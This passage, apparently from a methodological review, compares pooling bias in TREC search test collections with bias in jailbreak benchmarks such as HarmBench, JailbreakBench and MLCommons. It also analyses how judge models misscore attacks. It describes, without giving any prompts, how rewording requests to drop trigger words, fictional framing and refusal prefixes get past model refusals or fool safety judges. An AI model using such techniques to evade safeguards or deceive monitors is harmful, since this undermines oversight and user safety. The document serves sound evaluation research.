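Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Yilmaz and colleagues to the quality of the two sets of judgments. The TREC-8 pools were ten times as deep, drew on 71 runs instead of a handful, and included some runs that people had helped to produce. The neural runs also differed in quality. In the 2019 track, the ten best runs in each task were neural, so missing judgments could lower their scores more than those of the mediocre neural runs on TREC-8. Neither study separates the effect of judgment quality from that of run quality.

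Rahman, Kutlu and Lease (2020), in *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval*, came closer by changing some of them one at a time. They took six TREC collections, rebuilt the judgments as if only a few randomly chosen groups had taken part, and ranked all the runs again. They compared this ranking with the one from the full judgments, using a version of tau that penalizes errors near the top more heavily, and noted how many groups were needed for the score to reach 0.9.

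- **Number of groups and depth of the pool.** On a 2004 collection, seven groups were enough with pools 20 deep. With three groups, the pools had to be 80 deep. Raising the number of topics from 50 to 249 didn't help.
- **Manual runs.** On the TREC-7 and TREC-8 collections, eight or nine groups out of about 40 were enough. Without the manual runs, it took at least half of the groups.
- **Collection size.** Two web collections with about 52 million pages each needed 12 of 13 groups and 8 of 9. Their pools were also shallow, at 10 to 25 documents per run, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to size.

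Rahman and colleagues measured agreement with the full judgments, so their method, like the leave-out-uniques test, can't detect relevant documents that every group missed.

The TREC-8 study shows more directly what manual runs contribute. Manual runs alone had found 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents. When Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and pooled the new runs instead, the new runs recovered fewer than 100 of them. One neural run found 50, while a version of BM25 that expands the query found two. The neural system thus found some documents that keyword systems missed, but people searching by hand in 1999 had already found them. Removing the 1,131 documents hardly changed the ranking of systems, with a tau of 0.98 for MAP, and the manual runs were good enough to still rank at the top. This test again included only three neural runs.

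A 2014 TREC task is at the other extreme. Systems recommended places to visit, using any page on the web and a profile of the user's tastes. *On the Reusability of Open Test Collections* (Hashemi, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) left out one team at a time and found a tau of only 0.39 for precision at 5. The assessors had judged nearly everything in the top five, but only about 16% of the pages at ranks 6 to 10. Accepting judgments made for other users removed much of the gap, which suggests that shallow pools and personal profiles did more harm than the open web. The order of the five best runs changed much less, with a tau of 0.8.

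| Judgments | Contributors | Pool depth | Result for systems outside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 71 runs, some manual | 100 | Neural runs moved by one place at most |
| Simulated keyword pool, passages | 5 or 6 keyword runs | 10 | Tau of 0.57 among neural runs |
| Touché 2020 | 12 runs, mostly keyword | 5 | BM25 still won; neural models changed order |
| Place recommendations, 2014 | 25 runs from 14 teams | 5 | Tau of 0.39 with one team left out |

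A collection's age explains little of this. The 1999 collection scored systems from two decades later fairly. TREC set up its Deep Learning track with neural systems in mind, but *Too Many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) found that the track's 2021 collection, whose assessors had run out of budget, was unreliable as soon as it was finished.

Likewise, there would be reason to distrust a jailbreak attack's score if the attack works differently from every attack the benchmark's builders used, or if it draws out answers unlike those they used to check the judge. Being newer than the benchmark is no reason to distrust it.

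### Gaps in newer collections

Chatbots have made searches longer and more personal, so results can differ more between systems. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, studied two TREC collections in which each question depends on the conversation so far. They removed one team's unique contributions at a time and counted the judgments that its systems would then have lacked. The average rose from 7.61 on the 2022 collection to 18.55 on the 2023 one. The 2023 collection had fewer contributing systems (28 against 38), included some based on large language models, and used topics tailored to individual users. The researchers could not tell how much each difference contributed to the increase.

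The number of missing judgments rose as conversations went on, yet the rankings became more stable. Systems returned increasingly different documents, but most of these were irrelevant, so counting them as irrelevant did no harm. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues still consider the later turns less reusable, because current systems do badly on them and a future system that does well could return many relevant documents that no one has judged. In some cases, ten turns into a conversation, a team would already have lost up to eight relevant documents.

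A study from the bank JPMorganChase, *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), compared 11 systems on four datasets, with GPT-4.1 judging relevance. The systems fell into six families. Five each had one purely neural system and one hybrid that merged its results with BM25's, and the sixth was BM25 alone. To check for bias, the researchers applied the leave-out-uniques test to one whole family at a time.

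| Dataset | Documents | Swapped pairs | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 57,000 | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 10,900 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 2.68 million | 0 | 0.008 |

The largest collection was the least affected, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the families returning more of the same documents there. This is reassuring for new systems that resemble these six families, but it is weak evidence about systems that don't. The test was also less demanding for BM25, because the five hybrids had already added many of its documents to the pool. GPT-4.1 judged the pools, so the ten swaps on TREC-COVID don't measure bias in that collection's original human judgments.

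### Wear from repeated use

A collection can also lose value through heavy use, even if its judgments are nearly complete. Researchers keep the methods that score well on it and train new models to imitate the best ones, so systems may come to fit the opinions of the people who judged it. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, using the 2019 Deep Learning passage collection, one of the most popular for neural search. Eight retrieval researchers made new judgments of its documents, with two researchers per topic.

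The new judgments often differed from those of the original assessors, but the ranking of systems stayed much the same. The average tau was 0.897, close to the 0.890 that an earlier study found for older TREC collections. Years of reuse had not made the overall ranking unreliable.

Some systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, did fall under the new judgments. Overfitting could explain this, but the GPT-4o reranker fell mainly when it reranked BM25's list and held up better when it reranked a list from a neural system. Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause is the reranker's sensitivity to the order in which it receives documents.

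The new human judgments gave stronger evidence that the collection is losing its ability to measure improvement. When they were turned into rankings and scored like the output of search systems, the best ranking reached an nDCG@10 of about 0.81. The leading neural systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80, so a higher score on this collection might only mean a closer match to the original assessors' opinions.

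## Tracing which models and attacks shaped a benchmark

The leave-out-uniques test is possible because NIST knows which run supplied each document. For a jailbreak benchmark, a reader usually has to piece together the equivalent record from the paper and its appendices. Maple and colleagues overlooked one overlap in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark. They plan to keep a list of the models that help make prompts or judge answers, and to check future target models against it.

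The first step of an audit is to put this information in a provenance table. It has a row for each component of the benchmark: the requests, the attack prompts, the judge, and the labeled answers that builders used to train or check the judge. For each row, the auditor writes down:

1. which attacks, models and judges helped to write, choose or label the component;
2. which of them the benchmark also scores;
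3. which way the overlap should push the scores, or "unknown" if it could go either way.

The third entry is a prediction, so it is best to write it before looking at the results. An overlap is a reason to expect bias, but it doesn't show that the bias exists or is large.

### How far the comparison with pooling goes

Most parts of a test collection have a counterpart in a jailbreak benchmark.

| Test collection | Jailbreak benchmark |
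|---|---|
| Search topic | Harmful request |
| Search system | Attack on a particular target model |
| Document the system returns | Answer the target model gives |
| Assessor | Judge |
| Pooled runs | Attacks and models whose answers the builders used to train or choose the judge |
| Relevance judgments | Labels on those answers |
| Relevant document nobody judged | Successful attack of an unfamiliar kind that the judge misses |

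The comparison fails because a test collection's documents are fixed, while a new attack usually draws out text that nobody has seen before. Once an assessor has marked a news story relevant, every later system that returns it gets credit. A new answer has no stored label, so the judge has to generalize from old answers and can err in either direction. Deeper pools help a test collection because they cover more of a fixed set. Since the set of possible answers is open-ended, the closest equivalent is to check the judge on answers from many different attacks and models.

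Unlike a search system, which can't rewrite a news story to satisfy the assessor, an attack can keep changing its prompt until a judge accepts the model's answer. Developers can also train their models to refuse the published requests. A jailbreak benchmark can therefore become less fair after its release even if nobody changes it.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Every row of HarmBench's table has overlaps. Two of HarmBench's attacks are transfer attacks, which take prompts built against one set of models and use them on others.

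| Component | What shaped it | Also scored | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, summarized by GPT-4; earlier request sets, including AdvBench | Models from the first three companies | Lower ASR on those models, if their training follows the policies |
| Prompts for two transfer attacks | Two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models for one attack; GPT-4 for the other | All five models | Higher ASR on all five |
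| Judge | Llama 2 13B Chat, trained on GPT-4's labels | Both models | Unknown |
| Answers used to check the judge | The benchmark's own attacks and target models | All of them | Accuracy unknown for later attacks |

Mazeika and colleagues wrote the requests by hand, using the policy summary as a guide. They removed requests that many people might make for good reasons and included some that a search engine could not easily answer. Because they chose requests for their content, they avoided the bias that comes from choosing them by how particular models respond.

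The judge depends more heavily on one model, GPT-4. The builders trained the judge in 15 rounds. In each round they collected 10,000 to 15,000 answers from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models, using templates they had written. GPT-4 labeled the answers, and the builders added an answer to the training set when GPT-4 and the current judge labeled it differently. The finished judge is therefore a smaller model that largely reproduces GPT-4's labeling. If GPT-4 mislabels a certain kind of answer, further rounds of this training will teach the judge to mislabel it too.

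To check the judge, people labeled 600 answers drawn from all the benchmark's models and baseline attacks, and the judge agreed with them on 93.2%. But the builders had also used these labels to tune the instructions they gave GPT-4, tracking the judge's accuracy on the same labels from round to round. The 93.2% is therefore probably a little high, even for the attacks in the benchmark.

JailbreakBench is smaller and drew on fewer attacks.

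| Component | What shaped it | Also scored | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a competition that fed into it, 55 new; categories from OpenAI's usage policies | Two OpenAI models | Lower ASR on OpenAI's models |
| Prompts from the string-search attack | Vicuna, an early open chatbot; reused on OpenAI's models | Vicuna and both OpenAI models | Higher ASR on Vicuna than on OpenAI's models |
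| Answers used to choose the judge | Three attacks on four models | All three attacks, two of the models | Accuracy unknown for other attacks |
| Judge | Llama 3 70B with custom instructions | No, but Llama 2 is | Unknown |

Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges on 300 examples. Two hundred were answers to attacks using AdvBench requests, 160 of them from Vicuna. The other 100 were harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, from an existing test of oversensitive refusals. Three experts labeled the answers to the attacks by majority vote, agreeing about 95% of the time.

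| Candidate judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as JailbreakBench's judge because it did about as well as GPT-4 and anyone can download it. The ranking of the judges depends on the examples, though. HarmBench's judge had beaten GPT-4 by 93.2% to 88.4% on HarmBench's own 600 answers, but it lost by 12 points on JailbreakBench's examples. Chao and colleagues noticed that it made many of its mistakes on the harmless examples, which were a third of the comparison. Both benchmarks compute ASR only on harmful requests, so a judge's mistakes on harmless ones are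 weak evidence about the errors in its ASR.

Some of JailbreakBench's builders had developed two of the three attacks behind the other 200 answers. This is normal, since the people who know most about attacks tend to build the benchmarks, and TREC's participants likewise supplied the pools used to score them. But it means that JailbreakBench validated its judge partly on its builders' own attacks before using it to score other people's.

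JailbreakBench reports ASR separately for each source of requests, which allows a rough test of whether a request's origin matters. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on four models, giving 16 comparisons between the AdvBench requests and the new ones. ASR was higher on the AdvBench requests in ten, lower in two and equal in four. One explanation is that researchers had developed attacks on AdvBench. But one of the four attacks was a hand-written template that had been online since March 2023, months before AdvBench appeared, and it also had a higher ASR on the AdvBench requests (100% against 84% on Vicuna). The AdvBench requests may just have been easier. Chao and colleagues attribute the differences to the mix of topics, and with only 18 AdvBench requests, a single request changes ASR by more than five points.

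### Why choosing prompts by a model's failures penalizes that model

To keep a test from being too easy, benchmark builders pick requests because a particular model has answered them, which puts that model at a disadvantage. None of the overlaps so far involved this kind of selection.

Suppose two equally safe models, A and B, each wrongly answer 200 of 1,000 candidate requests, including 80 that both answer. If the benchmark's builders keep only the 200 requests that A answered, and the models respond the same way again, A's unsafe rate will be 100% and B's will be 40%. Keeping only requests that a model refused, as StrongREJECT did, makes that model look safer instead.

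The best measurements of this effect come from ordinary language tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the questions that were easy for a given model from four datasets. They trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions, dropped the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated this until few questions met that threshold. They did this with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on every filtered dataset.

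The filtered tests were harder for nearly all models. On one dataset, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. A model also usually fell several places in the ranking on the test it had been used to filter. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already ranked too low to drop further, and no model rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested models separately from those used for filtering, so sharing the same starting model was enough to cause the drop.

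They found weaker signs of the same effect in tests where people wrote questions to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such test, most models did about as well as random guessing, while the target model did markedly worse than that. Only two of the models they studied had been targets, so this evidence is thin.

Filtering also selected doubtful questions. In two of the datasets, five people had labeled each question, and they agreed less about the questions that survived filtering by a stronger model. Some of those questions may have been hard, but others may have been ambiguous or mislabeled. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the filter keeps the question. Similarly, a search for requests that draw out unsafe answers will also find requests whose safe answers the judge mistakes for unsafe ones.

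Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several models might spread the disadvantage more evenly. They don't expect this to solve the problem of doubtful questions, since every model they tried selected them.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 uses several models to choose its requests, much as Phang and colleagues proposed. It started from about 12,000 public practice prompts for AILuminate, another MLCommons benchmark, which tests how models respond to hazardous prompts without an attack. Maple and colleagues cut these down to 264 in four steps:

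1. They put the prompts to 12 models, and the benchmark's own evaluator, a group of language models acting as the judge, marked each answer safe or unsafe.
2. They kept prompts with at least two unsafe answers, as evidence that the prompt could draw out harmful content.
3. They ranked these prompts by the number of safe answers and shortlisted the top 75 in each of 11 categories of harm. This left safe behavior for an attack to break.
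4. Two reviewers picked 24 prompts per category, preferring short, direct ones that would suit many attacks.

The full provenance table looks like this:

| Component | What shaped it | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source prompts | Public practice set | Fewer unsafe answers from models trained on it |
| Shortlist | 12 models and the evaluator | More unsafe answers without an attack from those 12 |
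| Final 264 prompts | Two reviewers looking for prompts that known attacks could transform | Higher ASR for attacks of those kinds |
| Attack settings | Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B | Higher ASR on these models, perhaps also on their relatives |
| Prompts for one attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Higher ASR on Qwen |
| Evaluator | 859 labeled answers from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models | Accuracy unknown for two attacks added later |

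Requiring two unsafe answers was meant to prevent one model's quirks from deciding which prompts got in. Ranking by safe answers then favors prompts with exactly two unsafe answers out of 12, which are also the most likely to have passed by mistake. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, independently of one another. A prompt that all 12 models answered safely would have about a 12% chance of two or more flags. If all 12,000 prompts were like that, about 1,400 would pass, more than enough to fill the shortlist's 825 places. The real number of mistakes depends on how often the evaluator errs on answers to plain prompts, but its published error rates come from answers to attacks. The reviewers may not have removed these mistakes, because they looked for prompts with a clear harmful aim, and a prompt can have one even if every model answered it safely.

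A model that took part in the screening would tend to look less safe on the plain prompts but more resistant to attacks. Every shortlisted prompt had at least two flagged answers out of 12, so the screening models' average unsafe rate on the shortlist was at least 16.7%. The eight models that MLCommons later scored averaged 11.08% without an attack. If one of the 12 screening models were scored and gave the same answers again, its unsafe rate on the plain prompts would tend to be higher. That would shrink its Resilience Gap, and a smaller gap indicates more resistance to attacks.

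#### The overlap with Qwen

The builders chose each attack's settings by testing its variants on three models and about 15 prompts. They left these prompts out of the results, so no attack is scored on prompts used to tune it. But the results do include one of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B.

Their estimate of the damage concerns the one attack whose prompts Qwen helped to generate. Let R be Qwen's unsafe rate over all 11 attacks in the results, and r its rate on that attack, both as fractions. If each attack supplies an equal share of the answers, Qwen's average over the other ten is (11R − r)/10. Dropping the affected attack therefore lowers its unsafe rate by

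R − (11R − r)/10 = (r − R)/10

Since r can't be more than 1, the drop is at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 0.40, for example, the rate could fall by at most six percentage points, and it would fall by three points if the affected attack had worked 70% of the time. The rate without an attack doesn't change, so the Resilience Gap shrinks by the same amount.

The bound leaves out the effect of using Qwen to help choose the other attacks' settings. If this raised Qwen's unsafe rate by five points on each of those ten attacks, its average would still be five points too high after the builders dropped the affected attack. To measure this effect, they would have to choose the settings again without Qwen and then rescore Qwen.

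The error could also affect other models' grades. MLCommons divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, the second-best of the smaller models on the plain prompts. Qwen is one of only three smaller models that took part. If Qwen is the reference, anything that inflates its unsafe rate under attack makes the other models' grades look better.

#### What the results can support

The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but almost all of this increase came from the three smaller models, one of which was used to build the attacks. Those three had an average Resilience Gap of about 21 points. For the average over all eight models to be 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero.

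Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from the same developers as two of the models that the builders used to choose attack settings. According to the provenance table, this connection might make them look weaker than they are. If it did, something else outweighed the effect.

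Maple and colleagues suggest that the gaps may be negative because the models failed to understand the transformed prompts, the evaluator failed to understand the answers, or the models recognized the attacks and refused. The selection of prompts could also have contributed. The builders chose prompts partly because their plain versions had drawn unsafe answers, which raises the unsafe rate without an attack and leaves less room for a positive gap. The results by category fit this explanation. Violent crime had the lowest unsafe rate without an attack and rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack, while sexual content had the highest and fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Under attack, the rates for all 11 categories were within eight percentage points of one another.

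The evaluator's errors make these differences hard to interpret. It misjudged 16.4% of the answers that humans had labeled unsafe and 37.9% of those they had labeled safe. These rates may be too low, because the builders had used the same answers to choose the evaluator. Nine reviewers labeled the first 40 answers and agreed well on whether they were unsafe, but a single reviewer labeled the rest. The builders also dropped a twelfth attack from the results after finding that the evaluator could not handle it. The benchmark may therefore leave out attacks that the evaluator cannot handle, whether or not they work.

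The grades compare models under the same evaluator, which removes some of their shared error. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error may differ between attacks or models. The results are good evidence that these attacks affected the smaller models more than the larger ones in this test, but poor evidence for ranking two models a few points apart. Outsiders can't complete the audit because MLCommons keeps the identity of the attacks secret to prevent developers from training against them.

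### Repeated requests and trigger words

A provenance table should also trace requests back to older benchmarks, because flaws in those requests carry over when they are reused. AdvBench is the most common source, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 different harmful behaviors among its 520 requests.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition among benchmark requests with a language model that scores how similar two sentences are, up to a maximum of 1. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95. At the looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% had a close match, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with close matches for 16% of its standard requests, but that was still over four times the share in a comparable math sample.

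Repeating a request gives it extra weight in the score. If 50 of 500 requests are versions of the same one, an attack that works on that request gains ten percentage points for a single success. The benchmark then favors attacks that suit the repeated topics. Repetition also makes the results look more certain than they are, because the usual formulas treat every request as independent evidence.

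Near-copies in a benchmark can greatly weaken safety claims. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, it takes 299 independent prompts to bring its chance of a perfect score below 5%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which would make the chance about 0.5% if they were all independent. But Golchin and Wetter had only 207 requests left after removing near-copies, and with 207 the chance is 12%. With 58 it is 56%. The 12% and 56% figures assume that a model treats all versions of a request alike. If it sometimes answers one version and refuses another, the true chance is lower.

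Golchin and Wetter also found that the requests are unusually blunt. Many contain trigger words, which name a crime or express a wish to avoid getting caught. People with bad intentions have good reason to avoid such language. To test how much trigger words matter, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 reword the requests without them while keeping their harmful purpose, and gave both versions to ten models.

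| Request set | Requests used | Average ASR, original wording | Average ASR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (standard requests) | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

They conclude that the models were refusing requests more for their wording than for their intent, and that these request sets make models look safer than they are. In their own experiment, GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the answers, so it may have been too lenient in judging whether its rewording had kept the original purpose. But such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole result. If none of the reworded requests had worked, GPT-5.1 would have had to count about four in five failures as successes. The rewording also changed more than the trigger words, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from changing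 those words alone.

In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, partly to catch models and defenses that react to keywords. Llama 2, which had resisted most of their attacks, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Some of those requests were borderline, but a model that refuses so often will score well for safety on bluntly worded requests without having to recognize harmful intent.

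Blunt wording therefore favors defenses that react to suspicious language. It also favors attacks that disguise that language, because almost every model refuses the original requests and the attacks get credit for rewording that a careful person would have done anyway. Testing on a second benchmark may not reveal either bias. AdvBench supplied 25 of StrongREJECT's requests and 18 of JailbreakBench's, and HarmBench modeled its 200 standard requests partly on AdvBench. When an attack does well on all four, some of that agreement comes from AdvBench's influence on the other three.

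## Checking whether the judge errs equally for every attack

A provenance table can show that nobody checked a judge on answers from a certain kind of attack, but it can't show how often the judge gets those answers wrong. To find out, people have to label a sample of answers from each attack and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts.

The comparison gives two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. With p for the share of requests on which an attack really works, the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues gave for the average score becomes

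measured ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In their example, unequal errors made one of two equally safe models look worse. Unequal errors can also rank the weaker of two attacks first. This could happen if a judge catches 90% of real successes from both attacks, but attack B tends to produce long, confident answers with nothing useful in them, and the judge counts many of these as successes.

| Attack | True success rate (p) | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
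|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 39% |
| B | 30% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 48% |

A is ten points better, but B leads the table by nine.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A this is (0.39 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 40%, and for B it is (0.48 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 30%, which restores the correct order.

The correction requires accurate error rates. If people had labeled 50 of B's failures, the uncertainty in its FPR alone would make the corrected score uncertain by about 15 points either way, which is more than the gap between the two attacks. With 500, it would be about 5 points. The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them.

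The error rates must also come from answers like those in the benchmark. The MLCommons judge's published rates don't, so nobody can use them to correct that benchmark's scores.

A popular shortcut multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes. The result equals TPR × p, so the shortcut removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. In the example, it gives 36% for A and 27% for B. This order is right only because the judge catches the same share of successes for both. If the judge caught half of A's successes instead of 90%, A would get 20% and B would again rank higher.

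Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends the shortcut for judges that flag too much but says it doesn't help with judges that miss a lot. His data show how much a judge can miss. He ran four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation data, each labeled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models given a short written instruction. By majority vote, the labelers considered 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. The last two columns follow from Gao's precision and TPR figures.

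| Judge | Precision | TPR | ASR it would report | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The same answers would produce an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Multiplying each judge's ASR by its precision brings the HarmBench judge's figure close to the true rate but moves Phi's further from it. Gao didn't tune the instruction for the general-purpose models, so better wording might have helped them catch more of the harmful answers.

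Precision also depends on how often the attack works, so a value measured on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another. HarmBench's judge wrongly marked about 16% of the failures in Gao's set as successes. If it had the same error rates on an attack that really worked 5% of the time, it would report a 20% success rate, and only about a quarter of those successes would be real. Multiplying that rate by 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

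Labeling some of the answers that the judge rejected avoids these problems. The true rate is then

p = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × (share of rejected answers that are real successes)

with both shares measured separately for each attack. The second term is what the shortcut leaves out. It takes a lot of reading to pin down, because most rejected answers are plain refusals. If people read 100 rejected answers and find no successes, the true share could still be as high as 3%. That hardly matters for an attack that scores 80%, but an attack that scores 2% might really succeed more than twice as often.

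### Why errors differ between attacks

Many judges in the early jailbreak literature only checked whether the model had refused, which was a large and simple source of unequal errors. Souly and colleagues tried translating requests into Scots Gaelic, an attack that an earlier paper had reported as 43% successful against GPT-4, and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They found much the same with several other attacks.

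To measure the problem, they collected 1,361 answers to 60 requests, using 17 attacks and four models, and had five people rate how much each answer would help an attacker. They then compared these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the scores from nine automated judges. They also ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by each judge's scores and by the human ratings, and compared the two orders using rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

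| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT's written rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge | −0.023 | 0.900 |

Only the right-hand column matters for ranking attacks. A judge that added 0.2 to every attack's score would still have a rank correlation of 1. The GPT-4 judge overstated scores by about that much on average, but its correlation was only 0.157, so the overstatement must have varied a lot between attacks. Phrase matching tended to put the attacks in the wrong order altogether.

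Souly and colleagues' explanation is that attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse. They tested this with 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything. Since Dolphin hardly ever refuses, any drop in the quality of its answers has to come from the attack. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the attacks applied. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals on ordinary models tended to lower performance the most. A judge that only checks for refusals therefore makes its worst errors on the attacks it ranks highest.

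Better judges have removed much of this error, but style still affects them. Gao took harmful answers that a judge had flagged and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Presenting the answer as dialogue from a novel changed the verdict in 41% to 60% of cases for the three general-purpose models. Adding a refusal sentence at the start changed it in 39% to 88%. Two people checked 80 of the answers whose verdicts changed and found the harmful content still there in every one. The figures for the two Qwen models rest on only 47 and 16 answers, but the effect is very large. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) likewise found that small changes that leave an answer just as harmful can raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24.

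This is a reason to expect such judges to undercount attacks that hide a request in a story, since the answers tend to be stories too. HarmBench's judge was much less affected by framing. The fictional frame changed 1.5% of its verdicts, and all of Gao's frames together changed 3.4%. Gao still fooled it on purpose in 21 of 30 cases, with a search that used the judge's internal weights.

The judge in the MLCommons benchmark could have a similar weakness. Before scoring an answer, it checks for formats and encodings typical of jailbreaks and decodes them where necessary. This should make it more accurate on attacks the builders planned for. But if a new attack produces answers in a form the judge doesn't recognize, it may score them without decoding them. To check this, Maple and colleagues have an average of about 86 labeled answers per attack, and fewer in each group once they divide these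 into successes and failures.

The judge's error rates can also depend on the target model. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, handled harmful requests safely but in an unusual way, which two different judges often mistook for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates measured for an attack on one model may therefore be wrong for the same attack on another.

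### One attack, three scores

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much an attack's apparent success can depend on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results with three judges: phrase matching, an earlier jailbreak paper's classifier for rating how risky an answer is, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's written rubric. The table shows five of the attacks, and each score covers 150 combinations of request and model.

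| Type of attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by an attacking model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| String search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under phrase matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 translation answers from one model, Vicuna, that the classifier had scored. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, so at most 19 could be real successes. The classifier had counted 40 as successes, so at least 21 of those were wrong, and its precision on this attack was below 50%. Phrase matching counted the attack as successful on all 50 requests, so its precision was probably even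 lower.

The rubric judge was clearly closer to the truth here, but it may not be right everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check it against human labels, and StrongREJECT's accuracy figures come from a different model following the same rubric. The attack that the rubric judge scored highest, persuasion, also used prompts that Qwen3-30B had written itself. The classifier isn't more lenient on every attack, since it counted no successes for the fictional-scenario attack, while the rubric judge counted 56 out of 150. Someone would have to label those answers to find out which judge was wrong.

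The three columns also differ in how they handle multiple answers to a request. When an attack produced several answers, phrase matching counted the request as broken if any of them passed. The classifier scored only one answer, which another model had picked, while the rubric judge scored every answer and kept the highest score. Some of the gaps between columns may therefore come from the choice of answers rather than the judge.

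Changing the number of attempts reversed another result. An attack that keeps rewording the request beat the fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32% against Vicuna. The rewording attack ran five separate searches per request, while the fictional-scenario attack got one answer. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewording attack to one search and gave the fictional-scenario attack five answers, the fictional-scenario attack won by 66% to 16%. They used the rubric judge in both comparisons. Because they changed the number of searches and the number of answers together, the experiment can't separate the two effects. They didn't repeat the runs or claim statistical significance, though a swing of 82 points on 50 requests is hard to explain by chance.

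Extra attempts also add false positives, so an FPR of 5% per answer becomes 23% per request with five independent attempts. Correcting an ASR that counts broken requests therefore requires error rates per request, measured with the same number of attempts, but most papers publish rates per answer.

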